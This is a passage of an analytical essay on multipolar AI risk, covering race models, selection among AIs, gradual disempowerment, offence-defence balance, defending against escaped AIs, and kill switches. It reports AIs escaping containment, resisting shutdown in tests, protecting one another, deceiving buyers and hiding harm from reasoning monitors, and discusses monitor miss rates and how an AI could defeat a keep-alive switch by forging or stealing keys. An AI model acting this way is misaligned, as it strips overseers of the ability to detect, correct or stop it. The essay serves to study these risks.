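| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

*Chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas.*

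Disaster is more likely when there is more enmity between teams, and when they know something about any team's ability rather than nothing. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and the importance of ability (*μ*) at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

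These results count against the hope that rival AI developers will keep each other in check. A balance of power works best when rivals are about equally strong and can see each other's strength. But in the model, if all abilities are known and the top two teams are equal, the winner takes no precautions.

The model may be too pessimistic about real developers, because it assumes that the first team to build the AI wins everything and that taking precautions always slows a team down. A company that sells AI to hospitals may gain customers by being careful. The model also has no regulator and no way to enforce an agreement, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements, joint projects and mergers as remedies. It is too optimistic in assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster, because the team in second place could also release a dangerous AI.

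### Automated firms that trade with each other

A race ends when somebody wins, but ordinary competition between companies has no finish line. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story in which such competition slowly removes people from the economy:

1. Software companies sell an AI assistant that can do most of a manager's job.
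2. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all of them automate.
3. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, because human partners are too slow. Together they can mine, build and repair everything they need.
4. They supply people with cheap goods, so regulators find it hard to prove that anyone has suffered harm. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people.
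5. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, the companies are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs.
6. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. In one version of his story, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business, and the stricter ones either give in or fall behind. The story ends the same way each time. If he is right, shutting down one AI or one company would achieve little,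 because another would take its place.

The story is least convincing about ownership. If each company's AI did what the shareholders wanted, the shareholders would end up with the wealth, and the AI would be very unlikely to let them run out of water. At some point the companies must stop serving their owners, but how that happens is not very clear in the story.

One explanation is that the owners give up control a little at a time. A board that reviews its AI's decisions every week will be slower than a competitor that reviews them once a year, so it holds fewer reviews. The AI does as the board asks, but each unreviewed decision may be slightly worse for the owners. Every board might prefer that they all slow down but have no way to arrange it.

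A company that continues to serve people could fall behind one that doesn't, and the gap would widen faster if both grew faster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one company reinvests all its profit and grows by 10% a year, while another pays a tenth of its profit to human owners and grows by 9%. If they start out equal, the second still has 39% of their combined size after 50 years. If automation raised their growth rates to 100% and 90%, the second would have only 7% after the same period.

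Even then, the second company would be enormous, and a small company can survive beside a large one if the law protects its property. The story therefore works only if both markets and governments fail. In one version, governments fail because they can't shut the companies down without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

### Selection among AIs

Critch's companies become more automated because the others fall behind. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies similar reasoning to the AIs themselves. He argues that natural selection needs only three conditions, and that AIs will meet all of them:

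- **Variation:** there are many AIs, and they differ.
- **Retention:** new AIs resemble earlier ones, because developers copy and adapt what they already have.
- **Differential fitness:** some AIs spread more than others.

Competition then determines which traits spread. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI not to break the law and another telling its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Likewise, an AI that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to. He calls the resulting AIs selfish, meaning that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

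Hendrycks doubts that evolution would lead AIs to cooperate with people, as it often leads animals to cooperate with one another. Animals help those who can return the favour and those who share their genes. A much more capable AI would need few favours from people, and it would have far more in common with other AIs than with people. AIs could also go through many generations in the time a human takes to grow up.

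The main objection is that people choose which AIs to copy. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. Farm animals also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but breeders have selected them to be docile. Developers can look ahead, redesign a system from scratch and borrow ideas from competitors, none of which happens in ordinary natural selection. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that selection for usefulness makes AIs submissive and sycophantic.

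But breeders can select only for what they notice. Hendrycks points out that an AI can spread by merely appearing useful. For example, users may like a sycophantic AI even when its advice is bad. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds a related problem in a mathematical model where people can give extra resources to AIs whose behaviour they favour. In the model, if people target these resources too inaccurately, selection favours no helpful behaviour.

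A much simpler calculation shows why. Suppose people give a reward of 10 to each AI they judge to be helpful, they judge correctly with probability *a*, and being helpful costs an AI 4. (These numbers are also invented.) Being helpful pays only when

10*a* − 4 > 10(1 − *a*),

so people must be right more than 70% of the time. If AIs become better at looking helpful, people may fall below that level without realising it.

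Domestication also requires people to keep doing the breeding. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that AIs already do a substantial and growing share of the work of designing their successors. The AIs that are best at designing and spreading their descendants could therefore increasingly shape the next generation. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs which "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision could be a grave danger, so they disagree with Hendrycks mostly about whether competition would lead people to give up control of the breeding.

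That argument continues. In 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a warning about "Evolvable AI", followed by a critical commentary from Boudry and a short reply. Boudry recounts the exchange in *What Does AI Want?*.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its user asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they can't run without them. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, and they also need soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. Ideas have also needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers would usually die out.

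AI could remove this dependence. Companies and governments that replaced people with cheaper and faster AIs would outcompete those that didn't. As wages became a smaller part of the economy, consumers would have less say over what it produced. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to please voters, and one with automated police would have less reason to fear them. Each loss of influence would make the others worse, because companies could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising to weaken the remaining limits.

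This could happen while most people were becoming richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this stage relative disempowerment, since people have more than before but control a shrinking share of the whole. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

Taxing the AI companies and paying everyone an income is an obvious remedy, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison only partly supports their argument, since Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. However, Norway still needed its citizens to work and pay taxes, and AI might change that.

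The account is weakest on how people would react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the account includes only feedback loops that make the decline worse. People who were losing their jobs and influence would probably organise, strike and vote for politicians who promised to stop the decline, and they would start while they still had power. He also expects fear of advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

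Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that those who resist will eventually lose out to those who don't. A country that protected its human workers might become poorer and weaker than its neighbours. Resistance may also come late if living standards are rising, because people can easily mistake relative disempowerment for success. Jedlička argues convincingly that the decline would not be smooth, but he doesn't show that the people resisting it would win.

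Governments could at least check whether the decline has begun. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and tracking the fraction of major company decisions that AIs make.

### What competition does to models in experiments

Nobody can test these accounts as a whole, but researchers have tested whether competition changes how models behave. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. Another model played 20 customers, voters or readers, who compared two versions of each text and explained which they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning texts, and one of their two methods also trained them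 on the audience's explanations.

This table shows the results of that second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its original version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain | Harmful content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
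| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and the encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch cover was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

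The paper's summary makes the effect look larger than it was by giving relative increases. The largest by far, 188.6% more disinformation on social media, was a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The summary also pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in elections with a 22.3% increase in disinformation that came from Qwen. The researchers compared the trained models only with the originals, so some of the change may have come from the extra training rather than the competition.

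*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested selection more directly, in markets of 20 agents that solved difficult arithmetic problems. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, while the other charged them for the length of their output. When an agent went bankrupt, a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt replaced it. The agents never learned the payment rules or how well they were doing.

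After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes and fallen from 37% to 10% in the one that charged for length. Agents that wrote less also did less of the work needed to answer correctly, so accuracy fell in the second market even though it never rewarded wrong answers. When agents disappeared at random instead, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, so rewording the prompts doesn't explain the fall.

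Both sides of the argument over selection can use this result. Harmful traits spread even though no agent intended it, as Hendrycks predicts. But people wrote the payment rule that determined which traits spread, as Boudry and Friederich would point out. The second market is also unrealistic because wrong answers earn full price. Real customers pay full price for a wrong answer only when they can't tell it is wrong, which will happen more often as AIs take on work that people can't check.

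Selection can also improve behaviour. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the more successful agents survived and passed on advice to new ones. Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, while those running on GPT-4o became less so.

Pressure can also change behaviour without training or selection. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose between harmless and harmful memes. When the prompt put their economic survival at stake, all ten chose harmful memes more often, by about 15 percentage points on average. Under this pressure, the leading models were also much less likely to mention the harm in their written reasoning, which would make harmful choices harder for a monitor to catch.

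Better rules can prevent much of this. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) put AI sellers under three kinds of financial pressure in a simulated online market. When buyers could rely only on sellers' reputations, deception was about equally common under all three. Adding warranties nearly eliminated deception when the pressure came from higher platform fees or a debt crisis, but warranties were less effective in a price war.

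### Why markets and states have stayed governable

Human markets and states have always selected for success, yet they have remained at least partly governable. Most countries have banned child labour even though markets reward companies that cut costs, and states that compete for military power have also signed treaties limiting their weapons. Critch himself notes that competition has raised safety standards in some industries. This record is the best general reply to all three accounts, but its strength depends on why governing has worked so far.

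Part of the reason is that a government can impose the same rule on every company in its territory, so being careful is no longer a disadvantage. In the race model, a minimum safety level for every team would have this effect. AI does little to change this within one country, but a company may be able to move its work abroad, and governments may weaken their rules to keep it.

Governments have also usually had time to act. Societies could take decades to respond to industrial pollution because factories changed slowly. An economy of AIs might change too much between one law and the next. Regulators could use AIs to keep up, but they would then need a way to check those AIs.

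The most important reason may be that companies and states have needed people, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire. People had this leverage throughout the history of governing markets, so that history would be a poor guide to the future if AI ended the dependence.

They still have it today. Competition in AI is also easier to govern now than in any of the three accounts, because only a few competitors would have to agree. Much of the world's compute is in the United States and China, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most of the leading developers. Such an agreement will be harder to reach if training spreads to many smaller sites, or if people come to depend so heavily on AI that no government dares to interrupt it.

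## Whether defensive AI can beat hostile AI

Even well-governed competition between AI developers would leave some dangerous AIs. A criminal might already have a capable model, or an agent might already have escaped. Many people argue that good AIs will stop the bad ones because they will be more numerous and have more resources. Whether they could depends largely on whether attacking is easier than defending, which differs greatly between software and biology.

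### Where the claim comes from

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, the journalist Steven Levy asked its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether sharing its technology with everyone would empower villains too. Altman replied that most humans are good and together restrain the few who aren't. In the same way, he expected that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He was more afraid of a single, vastly powerful AI with nothing to counteract it.

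The blogger Scott Alexander quoted this exchange and objected to it in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagines people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise atomic weapons. They find a bomb that anyone can build from car parts and send the instructions to every household. Nobody gets a monopoly, but a slightly misbuilt bomb destroys half the planet, and this happens twice within a week. Spreading a technology protects people from a monopolist, but not from careless users if one mistake can do irreparable harm.

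Alexander also thought Altman was assuming that AI would improve slowly and that its owners could control it. If AI went from the level of a cow to far beyond human ability in a month, there would be no period in which many similar AIs could restrain one another. And if developers published everything, a careless one could run a dangerous design while a careful one was still testing it.

He has since softened his view. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written after the Hugging Face break-in, he writes that he had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak and let anyone compete with the leading laboratories. AI turned out to need so much compute that people who download a model can use it but can't easily build a better one. He puts closed models about six months ahead of open ones, which gives defenders time to notice a danger and prepare. He is now neutral about open weights,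 although he would be shocked if defenders prevented every disaster, even the small ones.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the claim more bluntly in a January 2024 interview with TIME: "it's my good AI against your bad AI". He wanted developers to share their work so that progress would be as fast as possible and bad actors would always trail. He compared good AIs taking down bad ones to the work of police and armies. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if anyone could download a powerful AI. LeCun answered that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly. His answer is reassuring only if a hostile AI, like a person with a gun, could do only limited damage before being stopped.

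LeCun also cited a RAND study that found AI at the time didn't help people make biological weapons, but he conceded that future systems were "a different story". In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, which *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026) transcribes, he still called the cyber and biological dangers "very widely overstated".

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the blockchain Ethereum, thinks people have to arrange for the defenders to win, whereas LeCun predicts that good AI will win. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) Buterin began a programme called d/acc to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. He later summed it up as "decentralized, democratic, and differentiated defensive acceleration" in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His examples in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate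 AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) include better fortifications, satellite internet and new ways to make vaccines, and he also wants better protection for computers and public information. He compares this to changing the landscape, because people can defend themselves more easily in mountains than on an open plain.

### The cost of attack and defence

The offence-defence balance is the amount a defender must spend to stop an attack, divided by the amount the attacker spent on it. If stopping a $3 million attack takes $1 million of defence, the ratio is 1 to 3 and the defender has the advantage. A ratio above 1 to 1 favours the attacker. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) invert this ratio in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, dividing the attacker's costs by the defender's.

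*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people also use the term for other things, such as how much damage attacks do or how difficult they are. Attacks might become cheaper and less damaging at the same time, so two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about which side AI favours.

The ratio can also change as both sides spend more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. The line didn't extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German plan exploited the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap, and Germany's extra forces would then have been less useful.

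Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a simple model of software. An attacker wants a "zero-day", a flaw that the defenders don't know about. If a program has *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them at random while the defenders find *D*, the attacker can expect to have

*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

flaws that the defenders have missed. With 10 flaws in total, if each side finds 5, the attacker has 2.5 on average. If each side finds all 10, the attacker has none. More effort by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defenders later.

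This assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they fix only a share *f* of them, the attacker can also use the unfixed flaws that both sides have found, and the formula becomes *A* × (*N* − *fD*) ÷ *N*.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Flaws the attacker can use if defenders fix all they find | Flaws the attacker can use if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
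| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

If defenders fix half or less of the flaws they find, better tools for both sides keep helping the attacker until there are no flaws left to find. Defenders also have to find flaws faster than programmers add new ones, which may be difficult if AI is writing much more code.

The model is also too pessimistic because it assumes that the two sides search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour the defenders. If both sides found flaws in the same order and each found 5, the defenders would already know all of the attacker's. Language models share many of their mistakes, which makes them poor checks on one another, but this similarity could help defenders find the flaws that attackers would find. A company could search its own code with the models that attackers are most likely to have.

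*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses that defensive AI helps only organisations that invest in defence. A hospital with old computers and no security staff could face much more capable attackers while its own defences stay the same.

Some contests never come to favour the defender, however much both sides scale up. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of missile defence, a ship fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of working and every missile that gets through hits the ship, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors produce 5 hits on average, and 100 against 100 produce 50. Firing enough interceptors to form a solid wall wouldn't work, because they would get in each other's way. So more AI on both sides eventually helps the defence only if the defence can cover nearly everything an attacker might target.

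### The record in cyber defence in 2026

Software flaws became much easier to find in 2026. By mid-November, the number recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

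At that steady share of 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws has probably doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to 1,400 out of 100,000. The number of victims may not have doubled, because a second way into the same company lets an attacker do little more damage. The count also leaves out any flaws that attackers are using secretly.

A rich defender can use AI to fix software flaws in large numbers. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and it credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Microsoft can send its fixes to customers over the internet, but a fix protects only the customers who install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to learn where the flaw was, then exploit it on computers that haven't been updated.

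Other software has fallen behind. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws AI has found in its Glasswing project. In a critical review, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). That is a fix rate of about 4%. At that rate, if both sides found every flaw in the 10-flaw example, the attacker could use 9.6 of the 10.

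It will probably rise as maintainers work through the reports. AI can write fixes too, but someone has to check that they don't break the program. In the meantime, the backlog of thousands of known flaws weakens an old argument for openness. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cites the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argues that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and knowing about them prompts programmers to fix them.

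These figures are good evidence that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to fixing them, but weak evidence about which side is winning, because they count flaws rather than measure the costs of attack and defence. A doubling in recorded flaws could mean that defenders are finally clearing out old mistakes, or that attackers have twice as many to choose from. It would be more useful to know how the cost of breaking into a typical company has changed over the past two years, and whether known flaws stay open for longer than attackers need to exploit them.

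### Why pathogens are harder to stop

A software company can send a fix to a billion computers almost as cheaply as to one. A contagious pathogen copies itself, but people have to make and deliver the vaccines, tests and filters that protect against it. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but a simple calculation shows how difficult they are to defend against.

In an invented example that ignores immunity, a disease starts with one person and the number of infections doubles every week. Defenders need 10 weeks to design a vaccine and another 20 to make and deliver it. By then infections have doubled 30 times, to about a billion. An AI that designed the vaccine in a day would reduce this to about a million, but even instant design couldn't lower it much further unless manufacturing and delivery also sped up.

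Slowing the disease can help more. If air filters that were already in place made infections double every two weeks instead, there would be about 1,000 infections after the same 20 weeks. Filters also work against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet. And they don't have to protect everyone. If each infected person would otherwise infect *R* others, the outbreak shrinks as long as defences prevent more than

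1 − 1/*R*

of the infections. When *R* is 3, that is two-thirds.

Buterin relies on this kind of defence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which discusses a scenario where a superintelligent AI kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories and solar farms by then, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. This is a fair complaint about stories in which only the attacker benefits from progress. However, the attacker could act without anyone's permission, whereas the defending AI would need millions of building owners to cooperate, most of them before anything had gone wrong.

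Having the better AI may also be less of an advantage in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model designed. If so, LeCun's plan to keep bad actors behind would fail, because an attacker could succeed even with a much weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

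Others are more hopeful. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* argues that biological weapons are hard to make and that better technology could eliminate pandemics. Alexander points out that the median attack in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and thinks governments would impose strict limits after the first few deaths.

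He admits that there may be no such warning if attacks are rare and AI improves quickly. If attempts happened about once every five years and AI went from slightly helpful to catastrophic in one year, the chance of an attempt during that year would be only 18%. AI might make attempts more frequent, as he expects, but it seems unwise to depend on a small disaster happening first.

### Whether well-behaved AIs could act

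Defenders might lose even where defence is affordable, because they can't or won't use their AI fully. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Steven Byrnes gives several reasons why well-behaved AIs might fail to stop a rogue one. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can.)

He first argues that attack may be easier than defence. This varies, as the examples of software and pathogens show, but an attacker can choose where to attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls a version of this the "single domain theorem": if an attacker can win in one area, and winning there is enough to take over the world, strong defences everywhere else are useless. But there may be few areas where winning is enough. A rogue AI that released a pathogen might kill many of the people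 who ran the power stations it needed, and one that broke into a bank would still need to turn the money into lasting control. Each extra step gives defenders another chance to stop the attack.

Byrnes also expects people not to trust their own AIs. An owner who can't tell whether an AI is loyal would be reckless to let it break into other people's machines or take over a power grid, even to stop a worse AI. This distrust is reasonable, given the evidence that models sometimes protect one another. But much defensive work needs little trust. For example, people and other software can test an AI's fix for a program before anyone uses it. Trust is a bigger problem when an attack lasts seconds and nobody has time to check what the AI is doing. Owners could then allow only easily reversed actions, such as disconnecting a computer, though an attacker might trick the AI into disconnecting things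 people need.

The law also handicaps defensive AI. A hostile AI can spread to any machine it can break into, but *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that a defensive AI would have to follow the rules that bind its operator. A security company has few rights outside its clients' computers. The police can act only within their own territory and after someone breaks the law, so they might be powerless against an AI that gained control through persuasion that broke no law. An army can act abroad, but doing so could start a war. The owner of a dangerous AI might also insist that it was safe and refuse to let anyone stop it.

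The law helps defenders too. They can hire staff, buy chips openly, warn the public and ask a court to order a data centre to disconnect a machine, while a rogue AI has to hide. Governments can also give defenders more powers in an emergency, but those powers could be dangerous if the defending AI were less loyal than it seemed.

Defenders would usually start with far more compute, although Byrnes lists limited resources as a further problem. If a rogue AI hijacked 1,000 H100 chips, OpenAI alone would have about 1,700 times as much computing power. In the 10-flaw example, if an attacker finds one flaw while defenders find and fix nine, there is only a 10% chance that the attacker's flaw is still usable.

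Defenders' advantage in compute is the best reason to expect them to win, but it has limits. OpenAI needs many of its chips to serve customers, and a hospital under attack can't simply borrow the rest. The advantage also disappears if the hostile AI is running inside a leading laboratory's own data centre or working for a powerful state. Compute helps most when the defence is a computing task. A thousand times more compute would find many more software flaws, but it wouldn't make maintainers install fixes or a vaccine factory run a thousand times faster.

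Finally, Byrnes thinks that good AIs would have to prevent bad ones from existing. He sees only drastic ways to do this, such as forcibly stopping everyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly AIs that humans can't correct. His conclusion follows if a single successful attack would be fatal, but not for fraud or ordinary break-ins, which societies survive all the time. Engineered pandemics are closer to the case he has in mind, but there may be less drastic ways to prevent them. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, which could stop some attackers before they had anything to release.

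## What a kill switch is, and who would hold it

People who can't block an attack may still be able to stop the AI behind it. This is harder than stopping a factory machine, because different organisations may control the software, chips, electricity and internet connection that an AI depends on.

### Where people can cut an AI off

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts kill switches by the part of an AI system they act on. This table applies this idea to six levels.

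| Level | Who can act | What stops | What else may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The company that runs the model | One customer's use of the model | That customer's legitimate work |
| Model access | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | Everyone's use of the model | Every product built on it |
| Software | Whoever runs the program that gives an agent its tools | The agent's ability to act | Other agents that use the same program |
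| Network | Internet providers, cloud companies or the victim | Traffic to or from chosen addresses | Other services at those addresses |
| Chip | The data centre's operator | Whatever is running on the chip | Other work that needs the chip |
| Data centre | The operator or the electricity supplier | Everything in the building | Unrelated services, perhaps including a hospital's |

Suspending an account does little damage, but the customer may be able to open another. Cutting a data centre's power is much harder to evade, but it hurts customers who did nothing wrong and doesn't affect copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

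The right switch depends on the threat. Suspending an account may be enough to stop a criminal who rents a commercial model. But an agent that has escaped unnoticed may be using several companies' computers, so stopping it could require several switches controlled by different people. Before anyone gives an order, they need to know where the incident is coming from, which switch would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that switch, and how to check that it worked.

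The person who controls the switch may not work for the AI's developer. At Colossus 2, for example, SpaceXAI could presumably cut the power to chips that Anthropic is using. This would be useful if Anthropic lost control of a model there, but it also means a competitor controls one of the switches.

Some specialists think the word "switch" is misleading. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that he would call a kill switch "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade an AI. He thinks these actions will fail unless companies decide in advance how to respond when something goes wrong.

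### Missed attacks and false alarms

A kill switch is useless until someone notices a problem. During the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes how OpenAI has since changed its procedure. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the activity. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It wants to make shutdowns fully automatic for severe problems.

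AI monitors still miss many attacks. Anthropic tested AI monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, with ten trials. Half of the attacks escaped detection in every trial, and the monitoring reliably caught only 8.

A more sensitive monitor would catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms. As an invented example, suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day and 10 of those tasks are dangerous. If a monitor flags 90% of the dangerous tasks and only 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will flag 9 dangerous tasks and about 1,000 harmless ones every day, so more than 99% of its alarms will be false.

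A company could pause all of these tasks while someone checked them, but it couldn't shut down a whole model a thousand times a day. So it makes sense to automate the narrow switches and require more evidence for the broad ones. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that allows this by letting an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. The product then blocks the passwords and other credentials the agent needs.

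### Machines that stop unless told to continue

An ordinary kill switch has to send a message to the machine, so it fails if something blocks the message. With a keep-alive signal, the machine stops when messages stop arriving. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could need a message from the authorities every minute to keep working. An AI that cut its own connection to avoid a shutdown would then shut itself down. To keep running, it would have to forge the message or steal the key that proves the message is genuine.

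The disadvantage is that ordinary faults would also stop machines. Suppose one message in a million gets lost. A single chip would stop about once every two years, but in a data centre with 100,000 chips, one would stop every ten minutes on average. Designers could fix this by letting a chip miss ten messages in a row before it stopped, but a dangerous AI would then have up to ten minutes to act after the authorities stopped sending the signal. A long fault at the sender would still stop every chip at once.

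A keep-alive signal is probably best for machines that can stop safely, such as those training a new model, and riskier for machines that help run a hospital. Chips that need a licence to operate would extend the same idea, perhaps to every country.

### Why an AI might let people stop it

A switch is more reliable if the AI has no reason to disable it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when this would be true. In their model, an AI has a plan that is worth *U* to a person, and *U* is negative if the plan is harmful. The AI wants whatever is best for the person but doesn't know *U*. The person does know it. The AI can do one of three things:

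- **Act:** it carries out the plan, which is worth E[*U*], the average of all the values the AI thinks *U* might have.
- **Switch itself off:** this is worth 0.
- **Ask:** it lets the person decide. A sensible person allows the plan if *U* is positive and switches the AI off if *U* is negative, so asking is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

Asking is never worse than the other two, because

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

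Asking is strictly better if the AI thinks that the plan might be good but might also be harmful.

Suppose a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one is worth −15, and the AI estimates a 70% chance that its plan is good. Acting without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5. Asking the person first is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the person will stop a bad plan. The AI therefore gains 4.5 by leaving the switch alone.

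People also make mistakes, so suppose the person has a chance *r* of making the wrong decision, whether the plan is good or bad. Asking is then worth 7 × (1 − *r*) − 4.5 × *r*, and the AI does better by acting without asking if *r* is more than about 39%. This threshold falls as the AI becomes more confident that the plan is good.

| AI's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of asking someone who is always right | Human error rate above which acting is better |
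|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7 | 39% |
| 90% | 7.5 | 9 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An AI that is certain its plan is right gains nothing by asking permission, so even a short delay is a reason to act without asking. If it is certain but wrong, it will treat an attempt to switch it off as a mistake to prevent.

This is a good argument for building AIs that are unsure about what people want, but it doesn't show that real AIs will accept being switched off, because the AI in the model already wants what is best for the person. Yudkowsky's staple-maker wants only staples, and it would learn nothing about how to get more of them from a person's decision to switch it off. In laboratory tests, some of today's AIs have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

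The AI might also become more confident about what people wanted as it learned more about them, and so have less reason to ask. That would be fairly harmless if its confidence were justified, but an overconfident AI would stop asking too soon.

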